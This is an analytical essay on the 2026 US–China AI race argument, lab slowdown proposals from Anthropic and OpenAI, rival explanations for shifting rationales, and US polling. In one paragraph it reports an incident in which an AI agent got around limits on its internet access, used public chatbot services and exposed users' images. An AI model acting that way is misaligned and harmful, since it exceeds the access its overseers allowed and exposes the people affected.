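This time Anthropic also slowed its own work. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones.

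A six-week delay is about a fifth of a seven-month lead, which is enough to matter if Chinese labs are not delayed too. The lead would probably shrink by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving existing models and preparing the next one while they wait. The 14-day rule matters more as a precedent than as a way to slow development.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but wanted limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability. Labs could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

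Altman and Brockman wrote that competition between companies drives progress and helps prevent any one of them from gaining too much power. They also wrote that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their own security. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that shared rules were necessary so that cautious labs would not fall behind. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

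They revealed that OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", which they did not estimate. The pause followed several incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展"踩刹车"* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting. In one, an agent got around limits on its internet access, used public chatbot services and exposed users' images. Anthropic's delay did not follow a particular accident. Delaying without an accident is better evidence that a lab is willing to put caution ahead of competition than pausing after one, which shows that the lab can react to danger.

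OpenAI suggested measuring a model's ability by its perplexity, or how badly it predicts text. Pachocki had published the company's own scores a week earlier. He admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

On December 4, Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's scores and offering to work on shared measures. He doubted that perplexity alone could serve as a limit. It misses much of a model's capability because labs add many abilities in a second stage of training, called reinforcement learning. Labs could also manipulate their scores or respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan's objections to how the limit would be set are serious, but he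 agreed with OpenAI that labs needed one.

| Statement | Rivals | Asked of others | Done alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's interview, September 2 | None named in the published remarks | Nothing specific | Earlier pause of some development |
| Pachocki, September 6 | OpenAI must stay at the frontier; China not named | Voluntary slowdowns, then compulsory standards | A promise to hold back "as needed" |
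| Amodei, September 12 | Authoritarian powers | Joint limits among democracies, then talks with others | Outside evaluators |
| Amodei, November 30 | Authoritarian states must not be first | A law | Six-week delay; 14-day wait |
| Altman and Brockman, November 30 | Careful labs may fall behind; countries compete for security | Shared limits on ability | September pause |
| Kaplan, December 4 | OpenAI as a partner in measurement | Shared measures | Publication of Anthropic's scores |

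### Opponents of a slowdown

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea before Amodei published his plan. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said on September 8. He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Bessent did not say whether anyone had asked China, which Pachocki and Amodei were both proposing that governments do.

If nothing else matters, no amount of danger from American AI could justify a delay. Few people could accept that literally, and Bessent's own government evidently thought that some delays, and some cooperation with China, were worthwhile. According to Parekh, the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's. In September it also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

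Trump also wrote a series of posts about winning the AI race in the week after Amodei's essay. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection that a slowdown would help China has some force if only American companies slow down, because a seven-month lead leaves little room to do so. It has less force against Amodei's plan, which kept the export controls and included an attempt to reach terms with China.

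Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, spoke against slowing down two days before the essay appeared. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Huang and Amodei had disagreed about China and open-weight models all year. Nvidia sells more chips when labs train more models, so it had an interest in faster AI development.

In *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused the American companies behind the plan of trying to protect their dominance. Its reporters pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power, developing models and preparing to sell shares. The article doesn't establish that officials in Beijing share this suspicion, but if they do, they will be reluctant to join limits that American companies have designed.

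Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has not shown why a Chinese lead would be so dangerous. He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because if AI may soon escape its makers' control, it's unclear why the country that builds it first should expect to benefit.

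### New evidence of danger

The labs' leaders may have called for a slowdown that autumn because the danger had grown. The facts about China can't explain the change in their advice. Brookings still put the best Chinese models at least several months behind the American ones, but Kimi K3 and Zhipu's new model were signs that the gap might be shrinking, and someone who cared only about keeping the lead would have called for more speed.

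Outside evidence supports part of this account. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, so the public does not have to rely entirely on the company's claims.

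Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is consistent with wanting the field to slow down, but it also means that competition limits how well outsiders can check whether a slowdown is necessary. OpenAI accepted a similar risk of helping other developers when it published its perplexity scores.

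The change was also less sudden than it looked. OpenAI had written in 2023 that labs might one day have to limit their growth in computing power. The Decoder reported that before the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was also asking for an international body that could slow AI development. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other labs had made their own appeal. These earlier statements make it less likely that the leaders invented their concern in September, but they also raise the question of why that concern took so long to affect their plans.

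### The rival as a reason not to go first

On a less favourable reading, the labs had changed only what they wanted from their rivals. They had once said they must go fast because others would, and now said they could go much slower only if others did too. Amodei still feared authoritarian states, and OpenAI still feared that careful labs would fall behind.

Fudenberg and Koh's model helps explain why a sincere lab might say this. With the example figures used earlier, two companies gain from slowing down together only if racing carries at least a 5% yearly risk of disaster. Hubinger's 10% over ten years, spread evenly, is about 1% a year. Companies that cared only about their profits would keep racing at that level, and faster profit growth would make them accept even more risk. Everyone else, who would share the disaster but not the profits, has good reason to want a law.

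Self-interest could also explain the appeals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it proposed a slowdown. A leader benefits if companies keep their relative positions. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think AI companies should regulate themselves. OpenAI's support doesn't rule out self-interest, since a company that has fallen behind may also welcome limits on the leader.

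Anthropic's lead is just as consistent with a sincere call for a slowdown. In February it had said it would delay if it was leading and the risk was significant, and by November it apparently believed both conditions were met. A company that only wanted to stop the race while it was ahead would have waited for others to agree before postponing its own training.

Lobbying is a better test of sincerity than essays. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, responded to the September appeals by noting that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Brockman's super PAC had opposed AI rules, citing the need to beat China. In November 2026 he asked for shared limits on superintelligence, but he and Altman did not ask for a law. Amodei did, and a company that supports a binding law gives up the freedom to change its mind when a competitor catches up.

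OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone for a time, which also shows that "nobody can slow down alone" is too strong. Neither has said how long it could wait, or how large a lead it would need before waiting longer. Anthropic's February policy made its lead a condition for delay, but the company has not published an estimate of that lead in months, so outsiders can't tell whether six weeks is close to the longest it could wait or far short of it.

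## Why the reasons changed

Since 2015 Sam Altman has given several reasons for building AI soon: Google, China, the possibility that spare chips might make a later AGI more dangerous, and then China again. In autumn 2026 he asked for limits. Changes like these have four plausible explanations. Speakers may pick whichever reason supports a request that benefits them. They may have learned something new. They may say whatever will persuade the listener. Or different people may be speaking, and nobody has changed their mind.

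All four can be partly true, but each leads us to expect something different:

| Explanation | What we would expect | An episode that fits | An episode that is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | The reason changes, but the request still benefits the speaker | Facebook citing China against privacy rules (2018) and a break-up (2020) | OpenAI's promise to help a careful rival (2018) |
| Belief | The request changes after new facts, even at a cost to the speaker | The labs' calls for a slowdown (2026) | Most reactions to DeepSeek's R1 (2025) |
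| Audience | One speaker gives different listeners different reasons at about the same time | Altman reportedly warning officials about China while the founders worried about Google (2017) | Amodei defending chip controls under both Biden and Trump |
| Turnover | Advice changes when the people change, and individuals stay constant | The move from restricting chip sales to promoting them (2022–2025) | Trump stopping and then resuming sales of one Nvidia chip within months (2025) |

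### Interest

*When the Chips are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, makes the most detailed case that companies' self-interest explains the change. It traces how technology companies used the China argument from 2017 to 2025. Liu's article in Transformer, which draws on the paper, covers in order Zuckerberg's testimony, the defence contractors' appeals, the chip controls of 2022, the campaign against SB 1047 and OpenAI's proposals of March 2025. The main finding is that companies used the same story about China to seek very different things, including military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation.

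Liu also documents who stood to gain. Palantir won Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Two other Trump advisers, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, came from Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI respectively.

These ties give people a motive, but they don't show that the motive decided what anyone said. In most of Liu's cases, a company used the China argument and hoped to benefit, so we can't tell from them what the company would have said if the argument had hurt it. The dispute over controls on chip sales comes closer to a test, because companies with different businesses disagreed, though all sides said they wanted America to win. Nvidia opposed the controls, and so did a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and doesn't sell chips,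 supported them.

Companies also oppose rules without mentioning China. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied corporate capture, in which public bodies come to serve companies rather than people. They listed 27 patterns of capture from research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

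They found 249 cases, or about two and a half per article. The most common were attempts to control the story, mainly by complaining that regulation stifles innovation or is red tape, and efforts to get around laws such as those on copyright or privacy.

The researchers chose moments when companies had unusually good reasons to lobby, so their total doesn't show how common capture is at other times. A warning that a rule will stifle innovation also fits one of their patterns, though some of these warnings are correct. Still, the leading complaints were about innovation and red tape. If companies use one argument against rules in Brussels and another in Washington, they probably care more about avoiding the rules than about either argument.

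### What chip controls do for Anthropic

Liu grants that some people who warn about China are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Anthropic seems a plausible example, because it has asked for tighter chip controls instead of fewer rules and kept asking after Trump's officials began to favour sales. But supporting a policy is strong evidence of sincerity only if the supporter stands to lose something from it.

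Chip controls seem to cost Anthropic little because it sells access to models, not chips. When Alibaba can't buy a chip, Nvidia loses the sale. Anthropic also stands to gain, because Chinese labs with fewer chips are weaker competitors. Companies such as Airbnb use cheap Chinese models, which are an alternative to Anthropic's. Chips that don't go to China may also become available to American labs.

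Anthropic also has a more direct grievance. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) cites the company's report that three Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models. Chip controls don't prevent this copying, but they limit how much computing power the copiers can use.

Anthropic probably gains more from the controls than it has lost by publicly opposing the administration's chip sales, but there appears to be no published estimate of either amount.

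Anthropic's pitch to investors offers some evidence that it believed an early lead in AI could last. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Amodei has applied the same idea to countries, writing that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one. So the company didn't invent the idea just for officials, though it also appeals to investors.

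Anthropic's postponement of a training run in November 2026 is better evidence than its support for chip controls, because by waiting it lost time against OpenAI and Google, neither of which had agreed to wait.

### Belief and turnover

Biden's officials seem to have changed their minds about what AI could do. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI in 2021 and 2022 became a worry about China in particular. According to Liu, several officials became more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

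That change of mind can help explain why the government tightened the chip controls in 2023 and 2024, but the first controls came out a month before ChatGPT, so it can't explain those. Some of the people behind the first controls had held such worries for years. Jason Matheny, for instance, already had them when he joined the White House, having researched threats to humanity's survival at Oxford.

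Companies can therefore use turnover among officials to advance their interests. A company that wants officials to make a certain argument doesn't have to persuade them if it can help people who already believe it into office. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an ally of several Trump advisers, gave $15 million to support JD Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

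Philanthropists can also influence who works on AI policy in government, even if every official is sincere. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, helped pay for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies under Biden.

But many of the people in this history stayed in their jobs. Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors in 2018, and in August 2026 he was still calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. Chinese AI companies had improved enormously in between. He might have been right both times, but nothing in his advice suggests that he noticed this improvement.

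### Audience

People who work in Washington often say that mentioning China gets results. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer. Marc Andreessen has said much the same about his own talks with policymakers. Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists talk about China "because it works".

Hashim inferred this from how often the lobbyists do it. The lobbyists could be mistaken, or they could be saying what their clients want to hear. Hashim later co-wrote *When the Chips are Down*, so his remark and the paper shouldn't count as separate findings.

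Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, said his party would not support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to uphold American technological dominance. His statement shows that he finds the argument useful, but he might have voted against regulation even if nobody had mentioned China.

In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) collected more than 300,000 words about AI from politicians, civil servants, companies, academics, campaigners and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. Much of the material came from committee hearings, and the public's share came from social media comments on those hearings. He sorted the metaphors into 22 types, which he calls narrative frames.

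Industry speakers mostly kept to the metaphor of a race, while academics and campaigners mixed many metaphors, including war. Stone points out that a race needs a prize and a champion but that its other runners can stay vague, which may be why "bad actors" worked so well in 2023. A war needs a convincing enemy. He thinks campaigners frighten people with talk of war without giving them a convincing enemy, so the public settles on a foreign state and ends up supporting its own country's technology companies.

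The last part is a guess about how people reason. Social media comments don't show what persuaded the people who wrote them, so Stone would need an experiment to find that out. He describes an experiment in which 500 people read the same crime statistics. Those who read about crime as a beast tended to favour more policing, and those who read about it as a virus tended to favour social reform. This is good evidence that metaphors can influence opinions, but it was about crime, not AI. Stone also advises people on how to talk about AI policy, so he has a professional interest in the claim that wording matters.

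One of his own examples complicates this account, because the speaker described a race while asking for more rules. Amodei told senators that "as companies race to be the first" they should face regular testing and guardrails.

The consistency Stone found among companies is also some evidence against the audience explanation, since people who tailor their reasons to the listener should vary them. But the industry speakers at these hearings were all addressing legislators. Altman's reported behaviour in 2017 is more informative because he had two different audiences.

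The audience therefore seems to influence which rival a speaker names, while self-interest better explains what companies ask for. Neither explains the labs' appeals and delays in autumn 2026 well. These fit the belief explanation better.

### In defence of the speakers

If people stand to gain from a claim they make, that is a reason to check it but a poor reason to reject it. People who have checked the claim about Chinese competition have found that Chinese labs are only months behind the best American ones, and that Chinese leaders say openly that they want to lead the world in AI.

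People with no AI products to sell have also believed in the race. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing AI, as Abiri notes. The historian Niall Ferguson thinks there are two races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers. But he complains in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that neither is meaningfully regulated, so believing in a race doesn't commit him to deregulation.

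In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh criticises the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. He mainly disputes the claim that China is already in this race. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he concedes it is "plausible" that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. If so, underestimating China could be a very serious mistake.

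Critics have funders and commitments too. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which also funds the centre where Liu is a resident journalist. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. It has funded CSET and RAND, which Liu lists among the organisations that seem to have shaped Biden's China policy. So one foundation has supported both the thinking behind the chip controls and some of the criticism of it. Transformer discloses all of this in the article.

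Ó hÉigeartaigh has opposed talk of an AI race since at least his 2018 paper with Stephen Cave, *An AI race for strategic advantage*. Birhane and colleagues write partly to help people resist corporate influence. Neither these commitments nor Nvidia's sales make anyone's arguments wrong.

The critics are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Stone worked with a research centre at Cambridge, where Ó hÉigeartaigh is based. Another Cambridge group published Harding, Turobov and colleagues' *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays against the arms race metaphor. Its contributors do include outsiders, such as the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono. Rendall and colleagues' paper shares two of its three authors with the earlier *Against racing to AGI*.

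### Can talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous because it could come true. Rendall and colleagues agree that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Arbel and Tokson explain this with the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. One country arms itself out of fear, its neighbour takes this as a threat and does the same, and each points to the other's weapons as proof that it was right.

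The Chinese government has been able to read many American statements about an AI race. For example, after Trump's AI Action Plan, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins".

The payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use help to show that such talk does the most harm when neither side expects to gain much from restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone is worth 2, both racing is worth 1 and holding back alone is worth 0. If China thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will hold back, restraint is worth 1.8 to it on average and racing 1.6. If American speeches lower its estimate to 40%, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so racing becomes China's better choice. But if mutual restraint is worth 10, the same speeches don't change China's best choice, because restraint is still worth 4 and racing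 1.4.

The evidence that this has happened is thin. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" between American technology controls and China's response. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has published a complaint that talk of an AI race worsens distrust between the two countries. A Chinese institution has its own reasons to blame American talk, but its complaint is consistent with what the conference participant in Shanghai said in July 2025.

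China's public plans show little sign of a race to AGI so far, even those published since Trump's Action Plan. Officials had probably drafted much of the AI+ Initiative before they saw the American plan, so it is a weak test of whether China is racing in response. China could also be responding in secret.

Where China clearly did speed up, in making its own chips, it was responding to export controls, so it is hard to isolate any effect of American rhetoric. Chinese officials would have known that Nvidia could no longer sell China its best chips even if they had ignored every American speech. Trump later began to allow some sales again, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States has not consistently been racing either.

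American progress can also speed up Chinese labs without any speeches. Arbel and Tokson argue that when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it revealed that training models to reason at length would work, even though the company kept its methods secret. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. It may already have been working on the idea, but knowing that the idea worked would have been a good reason to put more people on it.

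If China does start racing to superintelligence, those who warned of a race will say they were right, and their critics will say the warnings caused it. The order of events could help settle this dispute, so it is worth keeping a record of what China was doing beforehand.

### What Americans think

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but many think China is ahead. In June 2026, 43% of the adults surveyed for Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. When asked which country was more advanced, 36% said China and 12% said the United States, although the published estimates put the United States slightly ahead.

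This wish to lead doesn't seem to come mainly from fear of China's progress. If it did, it should be strongest among people who think China is ahead. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead, by 43% to 30%, but much less likely to call American leadership very important, by 34% to 54%. The parties differ in many other ways, so this comparison isn't proof.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports stronger support. Of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at six or more out of ten. People who knew more about AI cared more about leading, but were no more worried about China. RAND concluded that the public shared the White House's view. However, RAND didn't mention any trade-offs in its two main questions, and people who want the US to lead may still oppose dropping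 safety rules to achieve it.

When pollsters do mention a price, most people choose caution:

| Survey | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% to 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead | Majority in favour |
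| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |

Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt funds. Schmidt has warned about China for years, so he had no obvious reason to want this result. The wording of the Fox News poll (Balara, 2025) favours caution, since few people will say they want AI developed carelessly. The polling firm Change Research asked the hardest question, whether voters prefer stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. A majority did, according to Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. An earlier survey by the same firm found majority support for keeping America's lead and slowing China down, so voters want both safety and the lead, but prefer safety when they have to choose.

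These polls measure opinion but don't test whether the China argument changes it. An older survey by America's New Majority Project tried to test this by asking people the same question twice. After they had considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, though only to 33%. That is a large change, but the survey had no comparison group, and people may have guessed which answer the pollsters wanted the second time.

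GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a report published in January 2019, describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to read different messages. Some read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, which barely changed their views. Others read Elon Musk's warning that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and their agreement with spending more on military AI fell by 27%. Everyone, including the comparison group, had first read that an AI arms race was beginning, so the message about staying ahead may have had little effect because it told them little that was new.

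No randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the China argument changes Americans' views of AI rules. The closest study is a summer 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation might harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported all five proposals for domestic AI rules they were asked about. The survey can't show how many more would have supported the proposals without hearing that argument, and harming innovation is a different concern from losing to China.

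The campaign against state AI laws may also help explain why the reasons changed. Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements from 2025 that urged a ten-year ban on such laws because "we can't let China get the upper hand". In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters recruited from online panels, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Of the Republicans surveyed, 77% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, although their party's House leader had ruled out meaningful regulation for the sake of American dominance.
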